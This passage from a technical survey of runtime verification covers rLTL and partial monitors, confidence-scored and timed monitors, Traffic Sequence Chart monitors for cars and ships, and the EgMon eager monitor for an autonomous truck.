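Mascle and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 97 formulas. All of them were monitorable in rLTL, and for 76 the rLTL monitor had more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor. The rLTL monitors were still small, with at most eight states, compared with at most six for LTL. On the 54 formulas that both methods can monitor, the rLTL monitors were about 1.5 times as large on average and took around 2.6 seconds to build, compared with 0.1 seconds for LTL.

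But much of the increase from 56% to 100% comes from a weaker definition of monitorability. A formula counts as monitorable in rLTL if it is always possible to decide at least one of the four bits, and that bit may be of little use. Under these definitions, the monitor for the blocked-car requirement outputs ???1 from the first sample at which the car is free or moving. For a car that sets off on an open road, that is the first sample of the drive, and the output never changes after that. The formula counts as monitorable, but an engineer looking for stuck cars learns nothing from the monitor.

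The drone example has a similar limit. After one stable and one unstable moment, the output is 0??1 for the rest of the flight, whether the drone wobbled for a second or has been shaking for an hour. No prefix can decide bits 2 and 3, because they depend on the infinite future. Graded verdicts are therefore most useful early in a run. Some formulas are also monitorable in LTL but not in rLTL. Mascle and colleagues give one that is always true, and so trivially monitorable in LTL. Their version has no deadlines either, and they name a real-time extension as future work.

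### Monitors that give up

If a requirement is only weakly monitorable, an engineer can keep the monitor and let it stop once it can no longer reach a conclusive verdict. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) introduces a fourth verdict, "give up", for the prefixes where this happens, which are called ugly prefixes. "Inconclusive" then means that a conclusive verdict is still possible.

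Their method starts from the finished LTL₃ monitor. For each inconclusive state, a program checks whether any path leads to a satisfying or violating state. If none does, it relabels the state "give up". With $N$ states and $E$ transitions, this takes time of order $N^2 + NE$ at worst, which is short unless the monitor is very large.

They demonstrate this on a simulated rover that inspects tanks in a nuclear facility. The rover starts in an area of low radiation, and the requirement depends on what its sensor then detects:

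- High radiation means that the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. The verdict stays inconclusive until it does so, and then becomes "satisfying".
- Medium radiation means that the rover must keep inspecting tanks, again and again. No prefix can decide this, so the monitor gives up.
- Any other event violates the requirement.

A conventional approach would reject the whole requirement because of the medium branch. The partial monitor still covers the other two branches, and when it stops, the rover can use the memory and processing time for something else. However, it does not check the inspections. If they matter, they need a deadline or a different method of checking.

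For "inspect tank 1 again and again" alone, the monitor stops without a verdict before the rover has moved, and it would do the same for the blocked car. Ferrando and Cardoso agree that rewriting the requirement is better in such simple cases. The method would also not have helped with any of the 43 formulas behind the 44% figure, since none of them is even weakly monitorable. It is useful for requirements with several branches, only some of which are undecidable from a prefix.

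Ferrando and Cardoso point out that knowledge of the system can also change the verdict. Suppose a driving function always switches itself off after two minutes without movement, and the car never moves again after that. A monitor given this information can return "violating" for the blocked car as soon as it observes the switch-off.

### A yes or no with a confidence level

All these methods return a conclusive verdict only when it is certain. The monitor in Fischer's *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) instead returns a guess of "true" or "false", with a confidence score, at almost every step, even for requirements that LTL₃ can never decide.

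The method assumes that the system is a finite Markov chain, meaning that it has finitely many states and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The monitor must observe the exact state at every step, and it needs a lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every transition that can occur. It doesn't need the number of states or the transition probabilities themselves.

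The monitor works as follows.

1. It records the states and transitions observed so far, together with the state of an automaton for the requirement.
2. It finds the group of states among which the system is now circulating, meaning that each can be reached from the others and no observed transition leads out of the group.
3. It assumes that the system will stay in this group and visit every state in it again and again. If such a run meets the requirement, the monitor returns "true", and otherwise "false".
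4. It counts how often the system has moved on from each state in the group, including moves from a state back to itself. If $m$ is the smallest of these counts, the confidence score is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-p_{\min}}\right)^{m}.$$

When the system enters a state for the first time, the monitor returns "?" unless the prefix already decides the requirement. In a finite chain, the system can enter a new state only finitely many times.

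The score is a likelihood ratio, not the probability that the verdict is correct. A score of 100 means that the observations are at least 100 times as likely under the chain that fits them best as under any chain in which the verdict could be wrong. The reasoning behind the formula is that if the group had an exit, the system would take it with a probability of at least $p_{\min}$ each time it left the state where the exit begins. The exit therefore becomes less plausible each time the system leaves that state another way.

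Suppose the car is blocked, the monitor samples once a second, and $p_{\min}$ is 0.1. After about 44 seconds without movement, the monitor returns "false" with a score of 100, predicting that the car will never move again. With $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the monitor takes more than seven and a half minutes to reach the same score. If the car then moves off, the verdict may change to "true".

Fischer proves that, with probability 1, the verdict is eventually correct and the confidence then grows without bound. However, an observer cannot tell when that point has been reached. The monitor may still revise a verdict of "true" or "false", unlike a conclusive verdict.

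Without the positive lower bound $p_{\min}$, an exit could be so improbable that no amount of observation would be evidence against it, and the score would always be 1. Such a bound is hard to justify for a car in traffic, because the chance that a queue moves in the next second changes with the time of day and depends on a traffic light or a train the monitor may not observe. The method seems better suited to a well-understood component, such as a controller that switches among a few modes, than to a whole drive.

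### When the clock alone decides

When a requirement has deadlines, the question becomes how long a monitor must wait for a verdict. Grosen and colleagues study this in detail for monitors whose observations include the current time.

Their example from the first section, "*a* within 10 time units and no *b* during the first 20", fits a handover from car to driver. At time 0 the car asks the driver to take over. The driver must do so (*a*) within 10 seconds, and the car must not change lanes (*b*) during the first 20 seconds. Any other event, such as passing a road sign, is irrelevant. The table applies their verdicts to the handover, adds the case in which the driver doesn't respond, and gives the earliest time each conclusive verdict could come.

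| Events so far | Time now | Verdict | Earliest "satisfying" | Earliest "violating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 s | inconclusive | just after 20 s | now, if the car changes lanes |
| none | 10 s | inconclusive | just after 20 s | now, if the car changes lanes |
| none | 11 s | violating | never | already reached |
| takeover at 3 s | 4 s | inconclusive | just after 20 s | now, if the car changes lanes |
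| takeover at 3 s, sign at 7 s | 13 s | inconclusive | just after 20 s | now, if the car changes lanes |
| takeover at 3 s, sign at 7 s, lane change at 12 s | 12 s | violating | never | already reached |
| takeover at 3 s, sign at 7 s | 22 s | satisfying | already reached | never |

At exactly 10 seconds the driver can still respond in time. If the driver doesn't take over until 11 seconds, a monitor that runs only when an event occurs reports the violation a second late. At a motorway speed of 120 km/h, the car travels 33 m in that second.

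A single lane change can violate the requirement at any time up to 20 seconds, but the monitor cannot give a satisfying verdict before then, whatever the driver or the car does. A test engineer therefore cannot use this verdict to stop successful runs early.

### How long until a verdict is possible

Grosen and colleagues use these earliest times to replace "inconclusive" with a more informative verdict, which they call a time-horizon verdict. It is a pair of numbers giving the minimum time that must still pass before a satisfying verdict is possible and the minimum time before a violating one is possible. At 13 seconds in the handover example, the pair is (7, 0).

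Both numbers in a time-horizon verdict can be positive. Suppose a shuttle must arrive at a stop between 20 and 40 seconds after departure. At 5.1 seconds, the verdict is (14.9, 34.9), because an arrival counts only from 20 seconds on and the shuttle can't have missed the window until 40 seconds have passed. Checking the requirement during the next 14.9 seconds would waste computing time.

These are lower limits, so a zero does not mean that a violation is imminent. During the handover, the zero for "violating" means only that a lane change at this moment would break the requirement. Determining whether the car is about to change lanes requires a forecast of its motion.

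Sometimes a verdict is certain to come, but there is no upper limit on the wait. Bollig gives an example from fault diagnosis, in which a monitor has to infer a hidden error from visible signals. In one of his systems, every error eventually produces a visible signal, so the monitor is certain to detect it, but the delay can be arbitrarily long.

If both numbers are infinite, no conclusive verdict can ever come, and monitoring can stop. This is the timed counterpart of "give up".

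A simpler calculation gives the time at which the monitor should next check the clock if no event arrives. At 13 seconds in the handover example, the next check is due at 20 seconds, and until then the software has to run the monitor only if an event arrives. This calculation considers only the passage of time, so it needs much less computation than a full time-horizon verdict, which requires a search over all possible future events.

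The wait can also be measured in events. Grosen and colleagues ask whether a conclusive verdict is possible within the next $n$ events. Under the requirement "no more than two emergency stops per trip", a violation is at least two events away after the first stop, however much time passes. After the second stop, it could be one event away, and the driving software could then drive more cautiously.

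### What an algorithm can check in advance

Before building a monitor, engineers want to know whether it can ever return a verdict. For timed requirements, the answer depends on how they write the requirement. Grosen and colleagues study timed automata, which are finite automata with clocks. A transition can reset a clock and can have a condition such as "the clock is at most 10".

Their main positive result concerns deterministic timed Muller automata. A Muller automaton accepts a run according to the set of locations that it visits infinitely often. If it is deterministic, swapping the accepting and non-accepting sets gives an automaton for the negated requirement with the same transitions. The check then has four steps:

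1. Find all states from which no run can meet the requirement. These correspond to a violating verdict.
2. Do the same for the negated requirement, which gives the states for a satisfying verdict.
3. Search backwards for all states that can reach one of these. The requirement is weakly monitorable if the initial state is among them.
4. The remaining states are the hopeless ones, where the verdict stays inconclusive forever. The requirement is strongly monitorable if the initial state cannot reach any of them.

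The algorithm handles clock values in groups, as the timed construction in the previous section does. (The version of the paper from August 2025 had an error in the proof for strong monitorability. The steps above follow the correction of October 2025.)

A nondeterministic timed Büchi automaton can express more requirements, but at a high price:

| Question | Deterministic timed Muller automaton | Nondeterministic timed Büchi automaton |
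|---|---|---|
| What is the current verdict? | computable | not computable |
| Is the requirement strongly or weakly monitorable? | decidable | undecidable |
| Is a violating verdict possible within $n$ events? | decidable | decidable |
| Is a satisfying verdict possible within $n$ events? | decidable | undecidable |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every automaton, however much time it has. Finding the current verdict is undecidable for nondeterministic timed automata because it includes deciding whether an automaton accepts every possible run. Before any event, the verdict is "satisfying" exactly when the automaton accepts every run, and Alur and Dill proved in the 1990s that no algorithm can decide whether it does.

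The right-hand column assumes that the engineer has an automaton only for the requirement. With a second automaton for its negation, the verdict and all the questions about $n$ events become computable again. Metric interval temporal logic (MITL) is a version of MTL that excludes conditions at an exact instant. An engineer can always build both automata for an MITL formula, negating the formula to get the second, so monitors for such formulas work. But Grosen and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can decide strong monitorability from the two automata, so an engineer may be able to run a monitor with no way to find out beforehand whether it can get stuck. Amara and colleagues' negation-counting rule helps with some of these formulas because it uses only the formula.

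Simple deadlines avoid the problem. Grosen and colleagues give a deterministic automaton for the handover requirement, so an algorithm can check whether the requirement is monitorable and calculate every waiting time in advance.

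## Passing an obstacle within 45 seconds: a monitor for visual traffic requirements

The handover requirement concerns only events and their times. Most driving manoeuvres also involve the car's position, its distance from other objects and the direction it points. Grundt and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) chose a typical example. A car approaches an obstacle that blocks the right lane of an otherwise empty two-lane road. It must move to the left lane, pass the obstacle and return to the right lane in less than 45 seconds. The manoeuvre must be orderly, and the car must keep a safe distance from the obstacle throughout.

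A program cannot check "orderly" or "safe distance" until somebody defines them. Lawyers, safety experts and psychologists all help write those definitions, and few of them read temporal logic. Grundt and colleagues therefore write the requirement as a Traffic Sequence Chart (TSC), a row of pictures with an exact mathematical meaning.

### How to read the chart

*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) traces these charts back to a visual language from 2014. Kemper and Etzien designed it so that engineers and traffic psychologists could discuss driver assistance systems for motorways. It inspired Damm and colleagues' TSCs in 2017.

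Each picture is a *spatial view*, which uses symbols for cars, lanes and other objects to show a condition that must hold throughout one phase of the manoeuvre. Its meaning depends on the relative position of the symbols, not their spacing. In an example from *Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026), a green car to the left of a white one means that the front of the green car is behind the rear of the white car. To specify a distance, the writer connects the symbols with a labelled distance line.

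The chart for passing an obstacle has four views in sequence and an hourglass symbol with the limit "< 45 s":

| View | Phase | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | pulling out | The car points to the left and is more than the safe distance behind the obstacle. |
| 2 | left lane | The car is in the left lane. |
| 3 | returning | The car points to the right and is at least the safe distance ahead of the obstacle. |
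| 4 | right lane | The car is in the right lane and still at least the safe distance ahead. |

The safe distance is the distance the car covers in two seconds at its current speed $v$, so at 5 m/s (18 km/h) it is 10 m.

Every chart also has a header, which determines the part of the run to which the pictures apply. Here the header contains the words "initial" and "exists": there must be some stretch of time, beginning when the requirement is activated, that matches the pictures. Formally, a run meets the requirement if there are times

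$$0=t_0<t_1<t_2<t_3<t_4<45\text{ s}$$

such that view $i$ holds at every moment from $t_{i-1}$ up to, but not including, $t_i$. Each view has to begin exactly where the previous one ends, so there can be no gap between them.

The chart differs from the original sentence. It replaces "orderly" with a fixed order of phases, and it requires the safe distance before and after the obstacle but not in the left lane, because a car that passes an obstacle must at some point be level with it. View 2 does not limit the gap to the side, so a car that passes with five centimetres to spare satisfies the chart. View 1 also requires the car to point left from the first moment. A car still driving straight towards the obstacle matches none of the pictures, so the activation has to coincide with the start of the turn. Because a monitor checks the chart, any mismatch between the chart and the intention behind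 it leads to wrong verdicts.

### One part for the pictures, one for their order

The monitor consists of two programs. *Spatial View Recognition* determines which views hold at the present moment. Each view translates into a list of arithmetic conditions that must all be true. For view 1 they are

$$x_{\text{obstacle}}-x_{\text{car}}>2v \quad\text{and}\quad \text{heading}>0,$$

where $x$ is the position along the road and a positive heading means that the car points left. If the sensors do not supply a quantity directly, such as the distance to the obstacle or the current lane, the program calculates it. It then outputs a timestamp and the identification numbers of all views that hold. There may be several or none, and they may belong to different charts, because one such program can serve a whole collection of requirements.

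*Temporal Evolution Recognition* receives only these numbers and timestamps. It checks whether the views have occurred in the right order and within the time limit, and returns the verdict. For this chart, Grundt and colleagues built it as a timed automaton, the kind of machine with clocks described in the previous section. Because the two programs are separate, an engineer who shortens the limit from 45 to 30 seconds has to change only the second one.

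### When a prefix fits the chart

To get from views to verdicts, the monitor keeps track of how far through the chart the car may have got. A prefix of duration $d$ *fits the chart up to $j$* if there are times

$$0=t_0<t_1<\dots<t_{j-1}\le d<t_j$$

such that view $i$ holds from $t_{i-1}$ up to $t_i$ for every $i$ from 1 to $j$. In other words, the car has gone through the first $j-1$ views in order and is now in view $j$. The time $t_j$ lies in the future, so only the part of the last phase up to $d$ counts.

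The verdict follows from this definition:

- *satisfying* if the prefix, or an earlier part of it, fits the chart up to 4 within less than 45 seconds;
- *inconclusive* if it is not satisfying, has lasted less than 45 seconds and fits the chart up to some $j$ below 4;
- *violating* in all other cases.

Grundt and colleagues state without proof that this rule agrees with the general definitions of the three verdicts, but the argument is short. If the four phases have already occurred, nothing later can undo them. If the prefix fits up to a smaller $j$ and time remains, one continuation goes through the missing views before the deadline and another leaves all of them, so the requirement can still be either satisfied or violated. If the prefix fits up to no $j$, some past moment belongs to no permitted phase, and no continuation can repair that. If 45 seconds have passed without success, no continuation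 can satisfy the requirement either.

A prefix can fit the chart up to more than one $j$, because views overlap. A car that has just reached the left lane and still points left is in views 1 and 2 at once. The monitor therefore has to keep all the possible values, just as an LTL monitor keeps the set of states that its automaton could have reached. For a monitor that reads samples, the update is simple. Let $J$ be the set of values before the new sample and $V$ the set of views that hold in it. The new set is

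$$J'=\{\,i\in V : i\in J \text{ or } i-1\in J\,\}.$$

The car either stays in its phase or moves on to the next one. At the first sample, $J$ is $\{1\}$ if view 1 holds and empty otherwise. The verdict is "satisfying" once $J$ contains 4 before the deadline, and "violating" if $J$ becomes empty or the deadline passes first.

### Success, failure and a car that waits

Three invented runs illustrate the rule. In each, the car starts 60 m behind the obstacle at 5 m/s, pointing slightly left. For simplicity, the car and the obstacle have no length. The monitor samples ten times a second, but the tables list only the important moments.

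In the successful run, the car keeps its speed throughout.

| Time | State of the car | Views that hold | Fits up to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m behind, right lane, pointing left | 1 | 1 | inconclusive |
| 6 s | 30 m behind, left lane, still pointing left | 1, 2 | 1 or 2 | inconclusive |
| 12 s | level with the obstacle, left lane, straight | 2 | 2 | inconclusive |
| 14 s | 10 m ahead, left lane, pointing right | 2, 3 | 2 or 3 | inconclusive |
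| 17 s | 25 m ahead, right lane, still pointing right | 3, 4 | 3 or 4 | satisfying |

The monitor reaches its verdict at 17 seconds, as soon as the car is back in the right lane, and nothing in the remaining 28 seconds can change it.

In the other two runs, the car never reaches the left lane. In one, it pulls out too gently and gets too close to the obstacle. In the other, it stops 20 m behind the obstacle and waits.

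| Run | Time | State of the car | Views that hold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| too gentle | 9.9 s | 10.5 m behind, right lane, pointing left | 1 | inconclusive |
| too gentle | 10 s | 10 m behind, right lane, pointing left | none | violating |
| waiting | 20 s | stationary 20 m behind, pointing left | 1 | inconclusive |
| waiting | 44.9 s | unchanged | 1 | inconclusive |
| waiting | 45 s | unchanged | 1 | violating |

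At 10 seconds, the first car's gap has shrunk to exactly the safe distance, so view 1 no longer holds, and view 2 doesn't hold yet. The car has hit nothing and could easily stop. If it braked, its safe distance would shrink with its speed and view 1 would soon hold again, but the verdict would remain "violating" because the sequence has already been broken. A single sample outside all the views is enough to break it, which makes the verdict prompt but also sensitive to a small error in the measured heading or distance.

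The waiting car stays in view 1 throughout. A stationary car has a safe distance of zero, so the chart allows it to stand behind the obstacle for any length of time, provided that it points left. If the car straightened up, the monitor would return "violating" at once, although the car would be no less able to pass the obstacle than before. At 44.9 seconds the prefix still fits the chart up to view 1, and the theory allows a continuation in which the car enters the left lane, passes the obstacle and returns to the right lane within the last tenth of a second.

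No real car can do that. Even accelerating briskly at 3 m/s², a stationary car needs about 3.7 seconds to draw level with an obstacle 20 m ahead. The waiting car therefore can no longer succeed after about 41.4 seconds, and the actual limit is earlier because it must also change lanes twice. A car that stops half a metre behind the obstacle cannot get round it without reversing, yet the monitor's verdict is also "inconclusive" until 45 seconds. "Earliest" in the rule means earliest for a monitor that has no information about how long a manoeuvre takes. Grosen (2024) confirmed in small test cases that assumptions about the system can allow earlier verdicts, and a car's braking limits are one such assumption.

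### Ending test runs early

Without a monitor, a test team that gives each of these three runs the full 45 seconds needs 135 seconds. If each run ends at its conclusive verdict, the runs take 17, 10 and 45 seconds, or 72 in total. The saving comes entirely from the runs in which the car's behaviour settles the verdict before the deadline. A monitor would save almost no time in testing a driving function that tends to freeze behind obstacles, because each such run lasts until the deadline.

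Grundt and colleagues also propose using early verdicts to decide when to stop a simulated drive during training. In reinforcement learning, a driving function improves by trial and error over many such drives, and there is little point in continuing one that has already failed. The paper gives no figures for the time saved in testing or training.

Stopping a test run at the verdict loses information about what the car does next. The car that pulled out too gently might have braked a moment later or driven into the obstacle, and the engineers would want to know which. A run that checks several requirements also has to continue until all of them have a conclusive verdict. If one of them is a requirement such as "never exceed 50 km/h", every run that obeys the limit has to continue to its planned end. Early termination therefore works best for manoeuvres with a definite finish, such as this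 one.

### What the tests showed

Grundt and colleagues tried their method on a few runs in CARLA, a simulator for autonomous driving, and describe one successful run in detail. From the simulator's data they calculated the distance to the obstacle, the safe distance and the car's direction, and marked when each view held. This shows that a program can recognise the pictures in driving data and that their order leads to the correct verdict. It doesn't show how often the monitor is wrong or how well it works with imperfect sensors, and Grundt and colleagues call the work a research preview.

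A master's thesis from the same year, Hakemann's *Automated Monitoring of Traffic Sequence Chart Specifications for Simulated Driving Scenarios* (2022), contains a more demanding test. Hakemann wrote a chart for a related requirement, that a car must stop within a certain distance of an obstacle. He then designed a set of CARLA scenarios and fixed the expected verdict for each in advance. The monitor received the simulated sensor data through ROS, a software framework for robots, and had adjustable tolerances for noise and for the gaps between samples.

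The monitor sorted the scenarios as expected. Its verdict came less than 0.4 seconds after the earliest moment at which the sensor data could justify it. This delay is irrelevant for ending a test run, but it would matter to a system that has to intervene, because a car at 50 km/h travels more than 5 m in 0.4 seconds.

Hakemann also looked for the monitor's limits and, taking the tolerances into account, constructed a scenario that violates the chart but that the monitor classified as satisfied. For example, if a monitor accepts positions that are up to 20 cm off, a car that stops 10 cm too close to the obstacle passes the test. Without any tolerance, however, a noisy reading could break the sequence of views in a correct run. The error he found is more dangerous than a false "violating", which only wastes an engineer's time, because a false "satisfying" hides a failure.

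The 2022 definition also assumes that the monitor observes the car continuously, which no real monitor does. Stemmer and colleagues reformulate the monitoring problem for finite, sampled observations. They show that engineers can build such monitors for realistic requirements, and that the monitors help make testing efficient by assessing the driving function while it runs.

### The same monitor on a ship

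The most detailed account of a chart monitor built by this newer method concerns ships. Hake, Austel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assessment of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, consider a ship that another vessel is overtaking on a collision course. The chart for the ship in front has four phases:

1. While the other vessel is more than 400 m away, the ship holds its course and keeps its speed between 4.5 and 5.5 knots.
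2. At a distance between 500 and 200 m, it may speed up and turn right.
3. Before the distance falls below 200 m, it must be at least 100 m away from the other vessel's projected course.
4. It keeps this clearance until the other vessel has passed.

Between 500 and 400 m, the conditions for phases 1 and 2 overlap. This gives the ship some freedom in when to begin its turn, so a monitor has to keep several values of $j$. As in the car example, the monitor first determines which views hold and then derives one of the three verdicts from their order. Hake and colleagues applied the monitor to simulated runs in which the ship in front behaved in different ways.

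They also explain that they preferred charts to signal temporal logic (STL) because complex spatial relationships are cumbersome to write in STL. They acknowledge that STL has the advantage of measuring by how much a ship meets or misses a requirement, while a chart monitor returns only one of three verdicts. For example, a car that returns to the right lane after 44 seconds gets the same "satisfying" verdict as one that returns after 17.

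Chart monitors have also run outside a simulator, again at sea. In *Using Monitoring of Maritime Traffic Scenarios in the Validation of Maritime Systems*, Austel, Panneke and colleagues (2025) applied a prototype to several tests of one scenario, some simulated and some physical with a research ship. The tests with cars, by contrast, all took place in CARLA. Austel and colleagues next plan to handle unreliable input data and to take the ship's dynamics into account in monitoring. Knowledge of the vehicle's dynamics would also have shortened the wait behind the obstacle.

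### Charts with choices and exceptions

A plain sequence is the easiest chart to monitor. The language also has operators for choice (one chart or another), concurrency (two charts at the same time), negation and implication. In 2022, Grundt and colleagues had timed automata for some charts and were considering Petri nets, a formalism for processes that run in parallel, as a more general basis. They left open which part of the language a monitor can handle.

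Traffic rules need implication more than any other operator. Grundt and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay in its lane if it has not recently indicated a lane change. This rule applies at every moment of the drive, so its header must cover all time intervals, not just one that starts at activation. A monitor then has to follow many overlapping attempts to match the pictures, each with its own starting time. The chart for passing an obstacle always gets a conclusive verdict within 45 seconds, but a "whenever" rule, like the pedestrian rule in the first section, can never get a satisfying one. If the required response also has no time limit, as in the blocked-car requirement, the rule may never get a conclusive verdict.

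Negation causes fewer difficulties in practice. Becker's *A Consistency Analysis Method for Traffic Sequence Charts* (2024) leaves it out because engineers seldom need it and because a negated chart allows almost any behaviour. For instance, a car that parks, reverses or drives into a field satisfies the negation of the four-view chart. The paper focuses on whether charts contradict each other, and Becker developed this work into a dissertation in 2026. Checking for contradictions before the test would catch conflicts like the one between the two braking rules in the second section.

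The other limit is computing load. Neurohr and colleagues point out that deciding whether every continuation meets a requirement can be as hard as deciding whether any run could meet it. For LTL, both problems are PSPACE-complete, so all known methods can take exponential time in the length of the formula. The simple rule for four views in sequence avoids this problem, but a general chart may not. Recognising the views also takes time, because the program has to check the many pictures in a large collection of requirements at every sample. Grundt and colleagues suggest that the part of the program that tracks the order could pass a list of the views that are still relevant to the part that recognises them. If a car is in view 1 and no other, only views 1 and 2 can affect the next step, so the program could skip the other two.

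### Scene graphs instead of pictures

Three of the DLR researchers' later projects build on this work, and one replaces the pictures with graphs. In *Abstract Scene Graphs*, Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle (2025) object that languages such as TSCs express relationships only indirectly, through geometry. A car is "in the left lane" if its coordinates lie between two lines, which becomes awkward when the road bends. In their graphs, cars, lanes and obstacles are nodes, a relationship such as "is in" is a labelled edge, and conditions on speed or distance are attached to the nodes and edges.

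One of their examples is a stricter version of passing an obstacle, with oncoming traffic. It has five phases:

| Phase | Distance to the obstacle | Distance to the oncoming vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| approaching | at least 5 m | no condition |
| changing lanes | at least 5 m | at least 30 m |
| passing in the oncoming lane | at least 2 m | at least 30 m |
| starting to return | at least 5 m ahead | at least 20 m |
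| back in the original lane | no condition | no condition |

This version has a minimum distance while the car is passing, which the four-view chart does not. It also includes the straight approach, so the monitor could start before the car turns.

To check a situation, a program builds a graph of the current traffic from sensor data, searches it for a part with the same structure as the required graph, and then tests the conditions on speeds and distances. Saxena and colleagues implemented this comparison as a proof of concept. It returns true or false for a single moment, so it corresponds to recognising one view, and a monitor would still need a second part to track the order of the phases. Searching for a matching part is NP-complete, and no fast general method is known for such problems. Saxena and colleagues concede that this limits the program's use in a moving car and that they need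 an alternative.

### Detecting unfamiliar traffic

The other two projects keep the pictures but use the monitor for something other than checking the car's behaviour. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) uses it to decide which data to record. A car with cameras, radar and lidar produces around 5 GB of data per second, far more than developers can store and search. The paper proposes giving the car a catalogue of spatial views for situations that the developers already know. The car records only when none of these views holds, in which case the situation counts as novel. In the chart monitor, the same signal, an empty set of views, meant a violation.

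The researchers tested this in CARLA with a catalogue of three views of a two-lane motorway: the car alone in the left lane, the car alone in the right lane, and another vehicle in the left lane at least 50 m behind. With an empty catalogue, the monitor classed every situation as novel, and with the three views it could distinguish known situations from new ones. This shows that the mechanism works, but a catalogue for real traffic would need many more views, and experts have to write each one. Tests with larger data sets, real drives and automotive hardware are future work, as is detecting novel *sequences* of situations, which would also require tracking their order.

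### Explaining a manoeuvre before it happens

In *Context-aware, Ante-hoc Explanations of Driving Behaviour* (Grundt, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), a recognised situation triggers an explanation for the passengers. The researchers divided an overtaking manoeuvre into four situations: approaching a slower vehicle, closing the gap, changing lanes and overtaking. For each, they drew charts of what the car may and may not do next. For example, when the car is within 25 m of a slower vehicle and the left lane is free, the display shows a move to the left in a green frame and overtaking on the right in a red one.

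They tested the system in one simulated overtaking manoeuvre, with data arriving 20 times a second. The monitors recognised each new situation in under a millisecond. This can only be the computing time, because a situation that begins between two samples can go undetected for up to 50 milliseconds. Each situation lasted more than two seconds, which left time to show the explanation before the next manoeuvre. The monitors ran on a workstation with 192 GB of memory and received ideal sensor data, so the result is weak evidence of how fast they would run on a car's hardware. No passengers took part, so it is also unknown whether such explanations increase trust, as they are meant to.

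The paper's text defines "approaching" as a distance of more than 25 m and "closing the gap" as a distance of at most 25 m, but the printed formulas swap the two conditions. Monitors built from those formulas would show each explanation in the other situation. A picture that everyone can read is a good basis for discussion, but somebody still has to check that the formula behind it means the same thing.

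### From the test track to the road

DLR's *Scenario-based Monitoring*, a project page, describes the technology as an experimental proof of concept and proposes further uses. A chart of unsafe behaviour could trigger a safety manoeuvre, and the car could hand over to a driver when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. The violating verdict in its current form would often come too late for these uses. For the car that pulled out too gently, the monitor reached this verdict at 10 seconds, when the car was 10 m from the obstacle and moving at 5 m/s. The car would have reached the obstacle two seconds later, whereas the handover in the previous section gave the driver ten seconds.

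## Cruise control on a research vehicle and in simulation: deciding before the deadline expires

Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep a safe gap from the car in front. Unlike passing an obstacle, which happens once, this task can go on for hours, and its requirements often contain short, recurring time windows. For example, the rule "whenever the gap falls below 20 m, restore it within 10 seconds" opens a new window at every sample where the gap is too short. For each window, the monitor can either wait for all the data or check at every step whether the data so far determine the verdict.

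### Waiting or checking at every step

A *delayed* monitor stores the measurements until the window closes and then evaluates the formula once. An *eager* monitor evaluates the formula after every sample, using the data collected so far. The table compares the two for a window that opens at 0 seconds.

| Requirement | Eager monitor: "violating" | Eager monitor: "satisfying" | Delayed monitor: either verdict |
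|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gap at 20 m or more for 10 s. | as soon as the gap is below 20 m | at 10 s | at 10 s |
| Restore the gap to 20 m within 10 s. | at 10 s | as soon as the gap reaches 20 m | at 10 s |

If the gap in the first row falls to 17 m at 5 seconds, the eager monitor reports the violation five seconds before the delayed one. At 100 km/h, the car covers 139 m in that time. In the second row, eager checking helps only a test engineer who wants to end successful runs early.

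### EgMon, an eager monitor for a truck

*A Case Study on Runtime Monitoring of an Autonomous Research Vehicle (ARV) System* (Kane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2015) describes EgMon, an eager monitor built for an autonomous heavy truck designed to drive in platoons. The truck contained parts from several suppliers, some of them black boxes, so the researchers could not rely on adding monitoring code to the software. Instead, EgMon reads the messages that the components broadcast to each other on the truck's controller area network (CAN). It sends no messages, so it cannot disturb the truck. A separate program translates the messages into yes-or-no statements such as "the speed is below 40 mph".

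The requirements are MTL formulas in which every window that extends into the future has a finite length. Each formula applies at every step of the drive, so EgMon has to follow many windows at once. When a new sample arrives, it does the following:

1. It updates the stored history of the smaller formulas inside the requirement, from the shortest to the longest.
2. It opens a new copy of the requirement for the current step.
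3. It inserts the known values into every open copy and simplifies the result. For example, "*p* and false" becomes "false".
4. It reports a violation for each copy that has become false. What remains of an undecided copy, its *residue*, waits for the next sample.

In one of the paper's examples, if the driver brakes while cruise control is active, cruise control must be off from 250 ms to 1 second later. At the moment of braking, the residue is "cruise control is off at every sample from 250 ms to 1 s". If cruise control is still on at 250 ms, the residue becomes false and EgMon reports the violation 750 ms before the window closes.

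Kane and colleagues prove that every verdict is correct and comes no later than the *wait delay*, the longest time the formula's windows could require. A delayed monitor meets the same limit, so their proof, unlike the LTL₃ construction, does not guarantee the earliest possible verdict. The difference matters when one window lies inside another. Suppose that cruise control must switch off within 500 ms of braking and then stay off for 250 ms, which gives a wait delay of 750 ms. If it stays on for the full 500 ms, no continuation can satisfy the rule. But by the published definition, EgMon reports that an "eventually" has failed only after the full wait delay, so it would report this violation 250 ms late.

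The work per sample grows with the length of the formula, the number of open copies and the number of relevant stretches of history. A one-second window leaves up to 1,000 copies open if the monitor samples every millisecond, but only 40 if it samples every 25 ms. On a slow processor, the eager checks might not finish before the next sample arrives. Kane and colleagues therefore added a hybrid version, HMon, which does the delayed check first and spends the remaining time on eager checks. They tested it with the first braking rule on a synthetic trace:

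| Time between samples | Violations reported early |
|---|---|
| 1 ms | all |
| 8.2 µs | some |
| 1 µs | none; every report came at the 1 s limit |

The truck study needed only one sample every 25 ms, so computing time would hardly have prevented eager checking of a rule like this one.

### What EgMon found in the truck's logs

Kane and colleagues checked data from the truck against six rules taken from its safety requirements. All six were simpler than the braking rule, which they did not run on that data. Two rules covered the heartbeat, a regular message indicating that a component is still working. One checked the message's status bit, and the other checked that its counter went up by one with each message. The remaining four rules checked for forbidden changes of operating state.

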